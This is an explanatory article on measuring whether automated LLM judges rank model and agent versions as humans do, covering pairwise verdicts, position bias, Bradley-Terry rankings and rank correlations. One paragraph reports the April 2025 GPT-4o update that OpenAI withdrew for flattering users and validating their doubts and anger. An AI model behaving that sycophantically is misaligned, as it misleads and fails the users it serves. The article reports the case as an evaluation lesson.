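# Whether automated judges rank model and agent versions in the same order as humans

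## What is compared: judges, versions and human preferences

Teams that build AI products regularly have to choose between versions. Suppose a team runs a customer-support agent, a language model that can look up orders and issue refunds as well as talk. The team might compare the agent customers use now with one that has rewritten instructions and one built on a newer model. It runs all three on 200 old support requests and has another language model read the results two at a time and pick the better one. That model picks the rewritten agent over the current one on 116 of the 200 requests, or 58%. The team needs to know whether customers would pick it too.

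The team could find out from its customers by running an A/B test, which gives different customers different versions and compares the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for engineers, describes this method and others. An A/B test takes days or weeks to reach significance and covers only changes the team has already deployed. Trained human raters give better judgements than any automated method, but they are expensive and hard to use often. An automated evaluation can run on every code change without affecting customers, but the guide warns that it can create false confidence if it doesn't match how people use the product.

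In this example, the model that picks is the judge, and the three agents are the versions. Versions, which research papers mostly call "systems", can differ in the underlying model, the prompt or the tools. Each support request is an item. The judge's decision on an item is a verdict, and a person's decision is a vote. The 58% is a pairwise win rate, the share of items on which one version beats another, given some rule for ties.

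### How a judge reaches a verdict

Most judges are general-purpose language models prompted to judge answers. Others are reward models, which developers train to give an answer a single score. In the procedure *JudgeBench* (2024) describes, a reward model scores two answers independently, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the use of language models as judges its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and described two forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and scores it. They also tried showing the judge a reference solution, which helps with mathematics, where a judge can easily accept a wrong answer that looks right.

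Scores for single answers can miss a small difference between two good answers, and they may shift when the team changes the judge model. Pairwise comparison needs many verdicts, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of versions. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) covered 63 versions and 500 prompts, so comparing every pair would have taken close to a million verdicts. Its pairwise judges instead compared every version with an anchor, a fixed opponent (an early GPT-4).

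A judge can also be asked for a score in several ways, and the same language model asked in different ways is, for practical purposes, a different judge. Gera and colleagues asked the same models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", and for a yes or no on whether the response was good, using the probability of "yes" as the score.

The order of the answers also affects pairwise judges' verdicts. Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question with the same model, showed them to a judge, then swapped them and asked again. GPT-4 gave a consistent result 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. The test was hard, since people could not always tell the answers apart either, and both models are long out of date. The remedy, which is still useful, is to judge each pair in both orders, record a win only if the same answer wins both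 times, and record a tie otherwise.

### How Chatbot Arena collects human votes

The best-known procedure for collecting human preferences belongs to Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023 and is now called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, and two models answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor can keep chatting with both until one seems better, then votes for it, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the names only after the vote. Its operators filter out conversations that mention a model or company name, since these could reveal which models are answering.

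Voters compare two answers instead of scoring each one because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same grading scale, while nearly anyone can say which of two answers they like better. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then turns the votes into one strength score per model, and these scores determine the ranking.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes that people cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, and the site draws a new pair after every vote. Visitors can also compare two named models, but those votes don't count. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. The same rules let developers enter several unreleased variants under codenames, see the results privately and withdraw any variants they don't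 want. So some developers already use Arena to make the same kind of decision as the support team, with the public as the judge.

About 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024, and Arena put the total at more than 82 million in 2026, far more than a laboratory study could collect. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and they noted that prompts typed into a chat page may look little like the work models do inside a business. Voters also bring their own prompts, so there is no fixed list of items that every model has answered. Anyone testing a judge against Arena must either have the judge evaluate the same conversations or run it on other prompts and compare only the final rankings.

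Pairwise voting suits agents less well, because a person would have to sit through two long sessions to compare them. Arena dropped it for its agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026. The leaderboard instead assigns models to sessions at random and measures what happens in each. At launch it combined five signals: whether users clicked approve or disapprove, whether they praised or complained, whether they accepted the agent's fix after correcting the agent, how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. The last two don't measure user preferences, so the leaderboard combines a human reference with automatic checks.

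### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on versions

Suppose the support team has customer votes on the same items as the judge's verdicts. It can compare the two in two ways. Verdict-level agreement is how often the judge's verdict matches the human vote on the same item. Version-level agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of the versions matches the human ranking. One can be high while the other is low.

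In a made-up case with 100 items, customers prefer version B on 60 and version A on 40. A "slanted" judge is biased towards A's style. It agrees with customers on all 40 items where they preferred A, but picks A on 20 of the 60 where they preferred B. A "noisy" judge is not biased towards either version, and gets 40% of the items wrong whichever version customers preferred.

| | Picks A | Picks B | Matches customers | Version it ranks first |
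|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 40 | 60 | | B |
| Slanted judge | 60 | 40 | 80 of 100 | A |
| Noisy judge | 48 | 52 | 60 of 100 | B |

The slanted judge is right far more often than the noisy judge, but it would lead the team to ship the wrong agent. The noisy judge's mistakes mostly cancel out, so it ranks the agents correctly. However, it shrinks B's lead to almost nothing, and with so few items, chance could easily reverse the order.

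Gera and colleagues make the same point about real judges. They argue that benchmarks for judges mostly count errors on single responses, while people mostly use judges to choose between systems. For that purpose, how the errors are distributed across systems matters. A judge that makes few errors can still rank one version much too high if most of those errors favour it.

### Preference, expert opinion and checked outcomes

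So far "human" has meant the customer. A judge can also face two other references, and the three don't always agree.

User preference is what people choose when they use a model or agent, as in an Arena vote or an A/B test. An expert label is the decision of someone with more knowledge or more time, usually following instructions. A checked outcome is a result that can be verified without anyone's opinion. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A user reading the transcript might be satisfied even if the agent had booked nothing.

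Chiang and colleagues compared users' votes with expert judgments on 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The experts were graduate students who judged the battles blind and spent three to five minutes on each, checking facts with a search engine. Users agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time for one opponent and 90% for the other. The researchers attributed most of the gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The gap affected the margins more than the order. Both groups preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B, but it won 81% of battles by the users' votes and 87% or 89% by the experts'.

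When two versions are close, the choice of which humans to consult can decide which one ranks higher. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated evaluations had generally looked good and that users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' preference and later called that "the wrong call". An automated judge that matched those users perfectly would also have favored the update.

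Checked outcomes can also be unreliable, because whoever writes the check can make mistakes. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, an agent benchmark. A researcher then found faults in the tasks and the grading, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With these faults fixed and a less restrictive setup around the model, the score was 95%. In another test, the same model was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result.

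Whether judges rank versions as humans do is mainly a question about user preference, which Arena records and the support team wants to predict. If the rankings match well, the judge can stand in for those users. A good match doesn't prove that the version they prefer gives correct answers or does its job, so a team that cares about this also needs experts or outcome checks.

### Where the practice comes from

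Researchers in machine translation faced this problem long before chatbots. Human assessment of translations is slow, so they scored systems with automatic metrics, above all BLEU, which counts the strings of words a translation shares with a human one. They tested the metrics by comparing their scores for whole systems with human scores, and the WMT conference made this an annual exercise. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that a few outlier systems often made a metric look much better than it was in these comparisons, and they turned to comparing systems in pairs.

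In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) used 2.3 million human judgements of single sentences, collected at Microsoft, from 4,380 systems. Many of their comparisons were the kind a product team makes, between an improved candidate and the current best system. Across 3,344 pairs of systems, BLEU picked the same winner as the human raters 74.6% of the time, and COMET, a neural metric trained on human judgements, did so 83.4% of the time. The raters had found a statistically significant difference in only about half of those pairs, and on that half agreement rose to 88.2% for BLEU and 96.5% for COMET. Most of the disagreement was therefore over pairs in which the raters had found no significant difference. The researchers still concluded that relying on BLEU alone had led to bad deployment decisions.

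In parallel work on summarisation, *SummEval* (2020) compared how metrics and human judges ranked whole systems, and *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) reported agreement across systems separately from agreement on summaries of the same document. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) looked only at pairs of systems with the small score differences common in practice. For these pairs, the correlation between human judgement and ROUGE, the standard word-overlap score for summaries, was close to zero.

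Language models began replacing translation metrics in 2023. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) had GPT-4 score translations from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores for each system. These averages ordered 89.8% of system pairs the same way professional raters did, a higher share than any metric achieved in the previous year's WMT comparison. GPT-4's agreement with raters on single segments was only moderate, with rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.38 where 1 would be perfect, partly because it gave so many segments the same score. In a variant without a human reference translation, 60% of its scores were exactly 95, but the averages still separated the systems.

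A few months later, Zheng and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, had six models answer them, and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with these people 85% of the time, while they agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures, which made the method popular, leave out ties. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people on the first part of each question 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time.

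They also plotted each model's average win rate under human and automated judges, and the curves were close together. But the six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as an assistant, to GPT-4, and almost any sensible judge would get most of that order right. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs of models, but only about 70% of the time on the most closely matched. The support team's three agents are probably more like the closely matched pairs.

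## How agreement between two rankings is measured

To measure version-level agreement, the support team turns the judge's verdicts and the customers' votes on its 200 requests into two rankings and compares them. Several choices it makes along the way can change the result even when the verdicts stay the same.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used a fairly typical procedure. Five judges re-voted on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, and each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. Han and Kim counted conflicting verdicts as ties and each tie as half a win, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model. They compared each judge's ranking with the human one using two standard measures, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ.

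### Judging each pair in both orders

Judges in 2026 still often choose an answer because of its position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges picked the better summary in each pair twice, once in each order. They picked the same position both times, and therefore different summaries, on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, found an average inconsistency of 31% across eight judges, with none below 24%. Han and Kim's judges did better and were consistent on 79% to 89% of comparisons.

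A judge's preference for the first answer matters most if the team always shows the new agent first. If two agents are equally good, and the judge picks the first answer on 30% of items and splits the rest evenly, the agent shown first wins 65% of the time (30% plus half of the remaining 70%). Randomising the order removes this advantage on average. Judging each pair in both orders cancels it on every item but doubles the number of verdicts. With three agents, and so three pairs, 200 requests need 1,200 verdicts instead of 600.

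The team then needs a rule for items where the two orders give conflicting results. Han and Kim counted these as ties, as Zheng and colleagues had recommended. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) averages the two results, and *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks a winner at random. If the judge has to choose a winner each time and a tie counts as half a win, all three rules give the same win rate on average, because each awards an average of half a win per conflicting item, but picking at random adds noise.

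The rules differ more when the judge can declare a tie. If it picks the rewritten agent in one presentation order and declares a tie in the other, averaging gives that agent three quarters of a win, while Han and Kim's rule gives it half a win.

A team can also estimate the position effect instead of cancelling it. *DIAL* (2026) describes how a Bradley–Terry model, explained below, can include display order as a factor that affects the outcome. This is useful if the team already has verdicts from only one order per item, provided the order varied across items.

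Running both orders can produce many ties, and not all of them are a bad sign. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one of which displayed citations. The correct verdict was a tie, so more ties meant less bias. On pairs with a moderate difference in quality, more ties meant that the judge could no longer detect the difference. The team can't distinguish these cases from the tie rate alone, but it can check whether the judge's ties fall on the items that customers also found hard to decide.

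### Counting wins and ties

Suppose the judge picks the rewritten agent in both orders on 98 of the 200 requests and the current agent in both orders on 66, which leaves 36 ties. There are three common ways to compute the rewritten agent's win rate:

- Counting each tie as half a win gives (98 + 18) / 200, or 58%.
- Leaving ties out gives 98 / 164, or 60%.
- Counting only outright wins, but dividing by all items, gives 98 / 200, or 49%.

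The 49% is higher than the current agent's 33%, but a reader who doesn't know the rule could easily mistake it for a defeat.

Counting a tie as half a win and leaving ties out always give the same winner for a single pair, but the two methods can rank versions differently. Suppose versions X and Y each face the same anchor on 100 items. X wins 30, loses 10 and ties 60, while Y wins 65 and loses 35. With ties as half a win, Y leads by 65% to 60%. Without ties, X leads by 75% to 65%. It's not obvious which version a team should prefer, because X loses to the anchor less often but Y beats it more often.

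Published studies treat ties differently. Gera and colleagues left ties out of both the judges' and the humans' pairwise win rates. Han and Kim used only comparisons in which the human voter had picked a winner, but their judges' final verdicts were ties 12% to 22% of the time. Counting those ties as half a win pulls the judges' win rates towards 50%, while the human win rates include no ties. This can make a judge look less decisive than the voters even if it agrees with them. Ideally the team would apply the same rule to verdicts and votes.

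### From wins to a ranking

The simplest way to rank versions is by their average win rate over all opponents. This works well when every pair of versions has met equally often, but human votes are often spread unevenly across pairs. A version that mostly faced weak opponents will look better than it is.

The Bradley–Terry model corrects for the strength of the opponents. It gives each version i a strength xᵢ and assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

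P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)))

With πᵢ = e^(xᵢ), the same formula is P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Two versions with equal strengths each win half the time, and a version whose strength is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time.

For example, set the current agent's strength to 0. The rewritten agent beats it 58% of the time, so its strength is 0.32. If the agent built on the newer model beats the current one 65% of the time, its strength is 0.62. These two strengths differ by 0.30, so the model predicts that the newer-model agent will beat the rewritten one about 57% of the time, even if the judge has never compared them.

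With more results than strengths to estimate, the formula won't fit every pair exactly. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the strengths that maximize the product of the predicted probabilities of all the observed results. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, set out the conditions under which this works. Adding 5 to every strength changes no prediction, because only the differences between strengths matter. One therefore has to fix either one version's strength, as with the current agent above, or the average. The comparisons must also link all the versions, directly or through others. If six versions are split into two groups of three, with no comparisons between the groups, the data can't determine a single ranking of all six.

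If a version has won every comparison, its best-fitting strength is infinite. Han and Kim avoided this by adding half an imaginary win for each version in every pair that had been compared.

The basic formula does not account for ties, and many studies therefore count a tie as half a win for each side. Ameli and colleagues describe two older extensions that give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao–Kupper model, a tie happens when the difference between the two versions seems smaller than some threshold. In the Davidson model, the chance of a tie depends on the geometric mean of the two strengths. Both models use a single number for how common ties are, and both had errors above 10% when fitted to ties in Chatbot Arena votes. Ameli and colleagues cut the error about a hundredfold by letting the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair.

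A deeper limitation is that the model scores all versions on a single scale of strength. If customers prefer A to B and B to C, the model implies that they prefer A to C at least as strongly as either. But real customers can prefer C to A, for instance if C is weak in general but good at what A does badly. No set of strengths can reproduce this circular pattern, so the team should keep the win rates for each pair as well as the final ranking.

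The choice between Bradley–Terry and average win rates often makes little difference to the judge's ranking. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the two mostly gave the same order when judges compared every pair of 18 models. Gera and colleagues tried both, along with the mean and median of the judge's scores, and found that the choice among the four had no significant effect on agreement with humans. The choice of judge and the way they asked it for a score mattered much more.

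When judges and people vote on the same comparisons, it also makes sense to fit both sets of votes in the same way. *DSArena* (2026), which compares data-science agents, fits one Bradley–Terry ranking to human votes and another to each judge's votes on the same 500 comparisons. If some pairs of agents were compared more often than others, that imbalance is then the same for both rankings.

### Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ

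Once there are two rankings, the usual way to compare them is a rank correlation. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, Pearson's r, computed on ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of versions and d is the difference between a version's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

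Kendall's τ uses pairs of versions. Let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The simplest measure is pairwise ordering accuracy, the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, C / (C + D). Kocmi and colleagues used it for translation systems. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is τ on a different scale. Every pair that isn't in the same order must be in the opposite order, so τ = 2 × accuracy − 1. A τ of 0.8 therefore means that 90% of pairs are in the same order, and a τ of 0 means that 50% are.

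Suppose people rank five versions in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a judge swaps B and C. Two versions move by one place each, so Σd² = 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The judge orders nine of the ten pairs of versions as people do and reverses one, so Kendall's τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The table adds three other judges.

| Judge's order | ρ | τ | Pairs in human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B D E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 of 10 |
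| B A C D E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 of 10 |
| C B A E D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6 of 10 |
| E A B C D | 0 | 0.2 | 6 of 10 |

The judge in the last row puts E first and keeps the other four in the right order. E moves four places and the others one each, so Σd² = 16 + 4 = 20 and ρ is 0, the expected value for a random order. Here, though, the zero comes from one badly misjudged version, not from random ranking. If the team removes E, both ρ and τ rise to 1. When ρ is low, it's worth recomputing it without each version in turn.

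The judge in the third row gets the same number of pairs wrong, but no version moves more than two places, and ρ is 0.5. Because ρ squares the differences in rank, a single large error lowers it more than several small ones.

Neither measure depends on where in the ranking a mistake falls. Swapping A and B changes either measure by the same amount as swapping B and C, but only the first swap would hurt a team that wants to ship the best version. Such a team also needs to check whether the judge and the humans have the same first choice.

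On real data, ρ is usually higher than τ. In Gao and colleagues' tests, one set of rankings by GPT-4-turbo had a ρ of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena and a τ of 0.84. Two of Han and Kim's judges had a ρ of 0.97 and a τ of 0.89. So a judge with a reported ρ of 0.9 isn't necessarily better than a judge with a reported τ of 0.8.

ρ and τ can also be used to compare rankings of individual answers instead of versions. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* computes them among the answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so its result is closer to verdict-level than to version-level agreement.

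### Near-equal versions and ties in the ranking

Both ρ and τ ignore how far apart the versions are. If people prefer A to B by 51% to 49%, reversing them is probably harmless, but it lowers the judge's score as much as reversing a pair that people split 80% to 20%. Thompson and colleagues describe a long argument about this in machine translation. The WMT organisers used ρ until 2013, then moved to Pearson's r on the scores, partly because ρ gave no credit for near misses. In 2021 they adopted pairwise accuracy, partly because Mathur and colleagues had shown that outliers could inflate r, but pairwise accuracy also ignores how far apart the versions are.

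Thompson and colleagues address this with soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how clearly the human scores and the metric's scores separate each pair of versions. For each set of scores, they randomly swap the two versions' scores many times and compute p, the fraction of trials in which the first version's lead is at least as big as its real one. A p near 0 means the first version is clearly ahead, near 1 that it is clearly behind, and near 0.5 that there is no visible difference. Each pair's credit is 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|, and soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs. Suppose the human scores clearly favor the first version, with p = 0.01, and the metric's scores favor it only weakly, with p = 0.40. Ordinary accuracy gives full credit for this pair, while soft accuracy gives 0.61. If the human scores show no difference, with p = 0.5, a metric that clearly favors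 either version gets about half credit.

Gao and colleagues compute τ only on close pairs, meaning pairs of models whose human ratings differ by less than a chosen threshold. They leave out pairs whose confidence intervals overlap, because the human votes don't clearly show which model is better. This τ is probably more relevant to the support team, since its agents are likely to have similar ratings.

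Exact ties between versions are rare when each score is an average over many items. They do turn up with small tests, with medians of coarse scores, or when a team decides to treat versions as equal because it can't separate them. The simple τ then has a problem, because a tied pair is in neither the same nor the opposite order. The usual correction, called τ_b, is

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_j))

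where T_h counts the pairs tied only in the human ranking and T_j those tied only in the judge's. If the judge in the five-version example ties B and C instead of swapping them, then C = 9, D = 0 and T_j = 1, and τ_b = 9 / √90, or 0.95. That is between the 0.8 for swapping them and the 1 for getting them right, which seems reasonable. For ρ, tied versions share the average of the ranks they would have taken, and one has to compute Pearson's r on these ranks instead of using the short formula.

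But τ_b gives no credit for a correct tie. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) show this in *Ties Matter* with an example about translation scores, which is applied to versions here. Suppose people rate four of six versions equally good, a fifth better and a sixth best. One judge ties the same four but swaps the top two, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. A second judge ranks all six without ties. It agrees with people wherever they saw a difference, but gets the six pairs among the four equal versions wrong. The two judges have almost the same τ_b, 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues propose an accuracy measure that also counts a pair as correct when both the judge and people tie it, which gives the first judge 93% and the second 60%.

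This accuracy is still defined when a judge ties everything, whereas ρ and τ_b are not, because their formulas divide by zero. If a study averages correlations over many groups and drops the undefined ones, a metric's average can rise if it gives every item the same score in the groups where it would otherwise correlate poorly. Deutsch and colleagues got a much higher correlation for a translation metric this way by rounding its scores into a few buckets.

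However, a team that followed the judge that swaps the top two would ship the second-best version, while a team that followed the judge with six errors would not. Accuracy with ties better describes how well a judge reproduces the whole human ranking, but it isn't always a better guide to whether the judge will pick the right version.

### Comparing win rates

Rankings don't show how far apart versions are, so some studies compare win rates directly. They compute Pearson's r between the human and judge win rates across pairs of versions. This correlation can be misleading, even though it seems more informative than a rank correlation.

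Pearson's r ignores a constant shift in win rates, even one that moves a pair across 50% and changes which version wins. Suppose people prefer the first version in each of three pairs 55%, 60% and 65% of the time, and the judge prefers it 45%, 50% and 55% of the time. The correlation is 1.0 because the judge's figure is always ten points below the human one, but the judge picks the wrong winner in the first pair, ties the second and is right only about the third.

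The correlation also depends on which version of each pair the team lists first. If the team swaps the order of the first pair, the human win rates become 45%, 60% and 65%, and the judge's become 55%, 50% and 55%. The correlation falls from 1.0 to −0.28, although only the labelling has changed.

A simple fix is to enter every pair in both directions, once as A against B and once as B against A, as Gera and colleagues do when they plot judge win rates against human ones. Both sets of win rates then average exactly 50%, so the correlation reflects any shift and no longer depends on the order in which each pair is listed. In the example, the correlation drops to about 0.38.

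Even then, r does not reflect errors of scale. Suppose that in three pairs, people prefer one version 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, and the judge prefers the same version 52%, 54% and 56% of the time. The correlation is 1.0 in both directions, although the judge's margins over 50% are only a fifth as large as people's.

Anyone who reports a win-rate correlation should therefore also report two other numbers. The share of pairs with the same winner shows how often the judge would lead to the right choice between two versions. The mean absolute win-rate error, which is the average gap between the judge's win rate and the human win rate, shows how far off the judge's margins are. In the three-pair example with the perfect correlation, the judge picks the same winner as humans in one pair and has a mean error of ten percentage points.

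The share of pairs with the same winner is similar to pairwise ordering accuracy, but it uses the head-to-head results instead of the final rankings. The two can differ if preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) or if some pairs were never compared directly. Gera and colleagues computed the share on 968 pairs of models with human votes. Across their 48 judges, its correlation with τ was 0.96 when they ranked the models by Bradley–Terry strength. Their measure of win-rate error, which squares the gaps instead of taking absolute values, was barely correlated with τ (−0.19).

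Many judges exaggerate the margin between models. When people preferred one model about 80% of the time, a judge based on Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This adds to the error in the predicted win rate but doesn't change the ranking. It can even make models easier to rank, since a larger margin can be detected with fewer items. But the exaggeration matters if a team wants to know how many customers will prefer the new agent.

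### Lean

The measures so far describe the judge as a whole. To see which versions it overrates or underrates, the team can compute each version's lean, which is the judge's win rate for that version minus the human win rate, averaged over its opponents. Gera and colleagues call this the judge's bias towards a system. A positive lean means the judge favours the version more than people do.

Here are possible results for the three support agents:

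| Comparison | Judge | Customers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten over current | 58% | 52% | +6 |
| Newer-model over current | 65% | 66% | −1 |
| Newer-model over rewritten | 57% | 62% | −5 |

The rewritten agent does 6 points better with the judge than with customers when it faces the current agent, and 5 points better when it faces the newer-model agent, so its average lean is +5.5 points. The newer-model agent's lean is −3 and the current agent's is −2.5. When every pair is compared, the leans add up to zero because one version's gain in a pair is the other's equal loss.

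The judge and customers rank the agents in the same order, so ρ and τ are both 1, and the mean win-rate error is only four points. The team still has reason to be careful, because the judge's win rate for the rewritten agent is six points higher than the customers'. If customers had preferred the current agent by 53% to 47%, the same difference would have made the judge pick the wrong one. The new instructions may produce a style that this judge favors and customers don't care about. If so, the next version with similar instructions will probably get the same undeserved boost.

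Human and judge scores can also correlate strongly overall but differ widely for one model. *FindLink* (2026), which tests models on judging connections between scientific findings, reports a ρ of 0.93 between human and judge scores for 12 models. One of them, Hunyuan-7B, got 3.48 out of 5 from people and 2.25 from the judge. Part of such a gap may reflect a stricter judge, and a judge that marks every model down equally doesn't change the ranking. The team should therefore check how much the gap varies between versions.

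Exaggeration also affects lean. A judge that exaggerates win rates, for example by turning 80% into 90%, gives strong versions a positive lean and weak ones a negative lean without favouring any version. Gera and colleagues correct for this by fitting a curve that describes how much each judge exaggerates and measuring how far each model's win rates depart from it. The standard deviation of the corrected leans summarises how unevenly a judge treats the models. Judges with a higher standard deviation tended to have a lower τ, with a correlation of −0.56.

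The same subtraction works for groups of versions. Han and Kim averaged the difference between judge and human scores over all the models from one developer. This is a way to check for own-family preference, a judge's tendency to favour models from its own developer.

### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | Versions that end up far from their human rank | Whether a low value comes from one version or many; how close the versions were |
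| Kendall's τ | How many pairs of versions are in the wrong order | How far a version moved; whether the mistake affects first place; how close the versions were |
| Pairwise ordering accuracy | The same as τ, as a share of pairs | The same as τ |
| Soft pairwise accuracy | Too much or too little confidence about a pair, as well as a wrong order | Whether the mistake affects first place |
| Win-rate correlation | Whether the judge's margins rise and fall with the human ones | Wrong winners, if each pair is entered only once; margins that are all too wide or too narrow |
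| Share of pairs with the same winner | Wrong choices between two versions | The size of the margins; whether the wrong choices involve the same version |
| Mean absolute win-rate error | Margins that are too wide or too narrow | Whether the error changes the winner |
| Lean | Which versions the judge overrates or underrates | Errors that cancel out across opponents; the difference between favouritism and exaggeration, unless corrected |

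## Theory: why accuracy on single comparisons does not settle the ranking

The slanted and noisy judges described earlier show that a ranking depends on which versions gain from the judge's errors. In the two extreme cases, the errors are either unrelated to which version wrote the answer or all favour the same version.

### Errors that ignore the version

Suppose customers prefer version A to version B on a share w of items, with no ties. The judge matches the customer's vote with probability q, whichever version the customer preferred. It then picks A correctly on wq of the items and by mistake on (1 − w)(1 − q) of them. Adding these together and rearranging gives

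judge's win rate for A = 0.5 + (2q − 1)(w − 0.5)

The judge therefore multiplies A's lead over 50% by 2q − 1. If q is 1, the lead stays the same, and if q is 0.5, the judge is guessing and the lead disappears. For values of q between 0.5 and 1, the lead shrinks but A stays ahead. With q = 0.66 and w = 0.60, the judge gives A a win rate of 53.2%.

Random variation in a win rate falls only with the square root of the number of items, so a lead about a third as large takes roughly ten times as many items to detect. A 95% chance of putting A first would take about 65 customer votes, but about 660 verdicts from the judge.

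Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, tried an extreme version of this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They scored models against an answer key that was right only 60% of the time and otherwise contained a random wrong answer, and the models' ranking barely changed. A related result, which Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, proved for comparing two classifiers, is that a fixed budget of noisy labels goes further with one label on each of many items than with several labels on the same items. A team with a noisy judge should therefore add requests before it pays for repeat verdicts. (Judging both orders is different, because that removes a bias.)

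To rank more than two versions correctly, the judge's accuracy, q, also has to be similar for every pair. Suppose X beats an anchor on 60% of items and Y beats it on 70%. If the judge is 90% accurate on X's items but only 60% accurate on Y's, it reports win rates of 58% for X and 54% for Y. It picks the right winner in both comparisons with the anchor but wrongly ranks X above Y.

### Errors that favour one version

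A judge that is right on 95% of items can still reverse the order of two versions, A and B, if its errors all favour B. If customers prefer A on 52% of items, and the judge wrongly picks B on 5% of all items, it picks A on only 47% and ranks B first.

The table compares this judge with the 66% judge on the same pair. It shows the chance that each judge ranks A, the version customers prefer, above the other version.

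| Items | Customer votes | 66% judge, errors ignore the version | 95% judge, errors all favour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 71% | 57% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 72% | under 1% |
| 20,000 | over 99% | 96% | under 1% |

More items improve the less accurate judge's ranking but worsen the more accurate judge's. With 2,000 items, the team would see 47% with a margin of error of about two points, which would look like a clear win for B. Han and Kim saw something similar in practice. For many pairs, some judges did not settle on the human winner at any number of verdicts tested.

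In general, the judge's win rate for A equals the customers' win rate for A, plus the share of items the judge wrongly gives to A, minus the share it wrongly gives to B. The order reverses when A's net loss from these errors is larger than its lead over 50%. The 95% judge can therefore reverse the order only when the versions are close. If customers split 60% to 40% in favor of A, the judge would still show A ahead with 55%.

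von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, propose a measure of how one-sided a judge's errors are. An error counts 2 if it turns a win into a loss and 1 if it turns a win or loss into a tie, or the reverse. The sign shows which version gained, and the score is the average over all errors, so it runs from −2 to 2. If it is 0, the judge's errors leave the margin between the two versions unchanged, and the winner stays the same however many errors there are.

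The slanted judge in the first section's example would score 2 in favour of A. The noisy judge would score 0.4 in favour of A, even though its errors did not depend on the version. Customers preferred B on more items, so the judge had more chances to make an error against B. We should therefore expect noise alone to produce a small score in favour of the weaker version.

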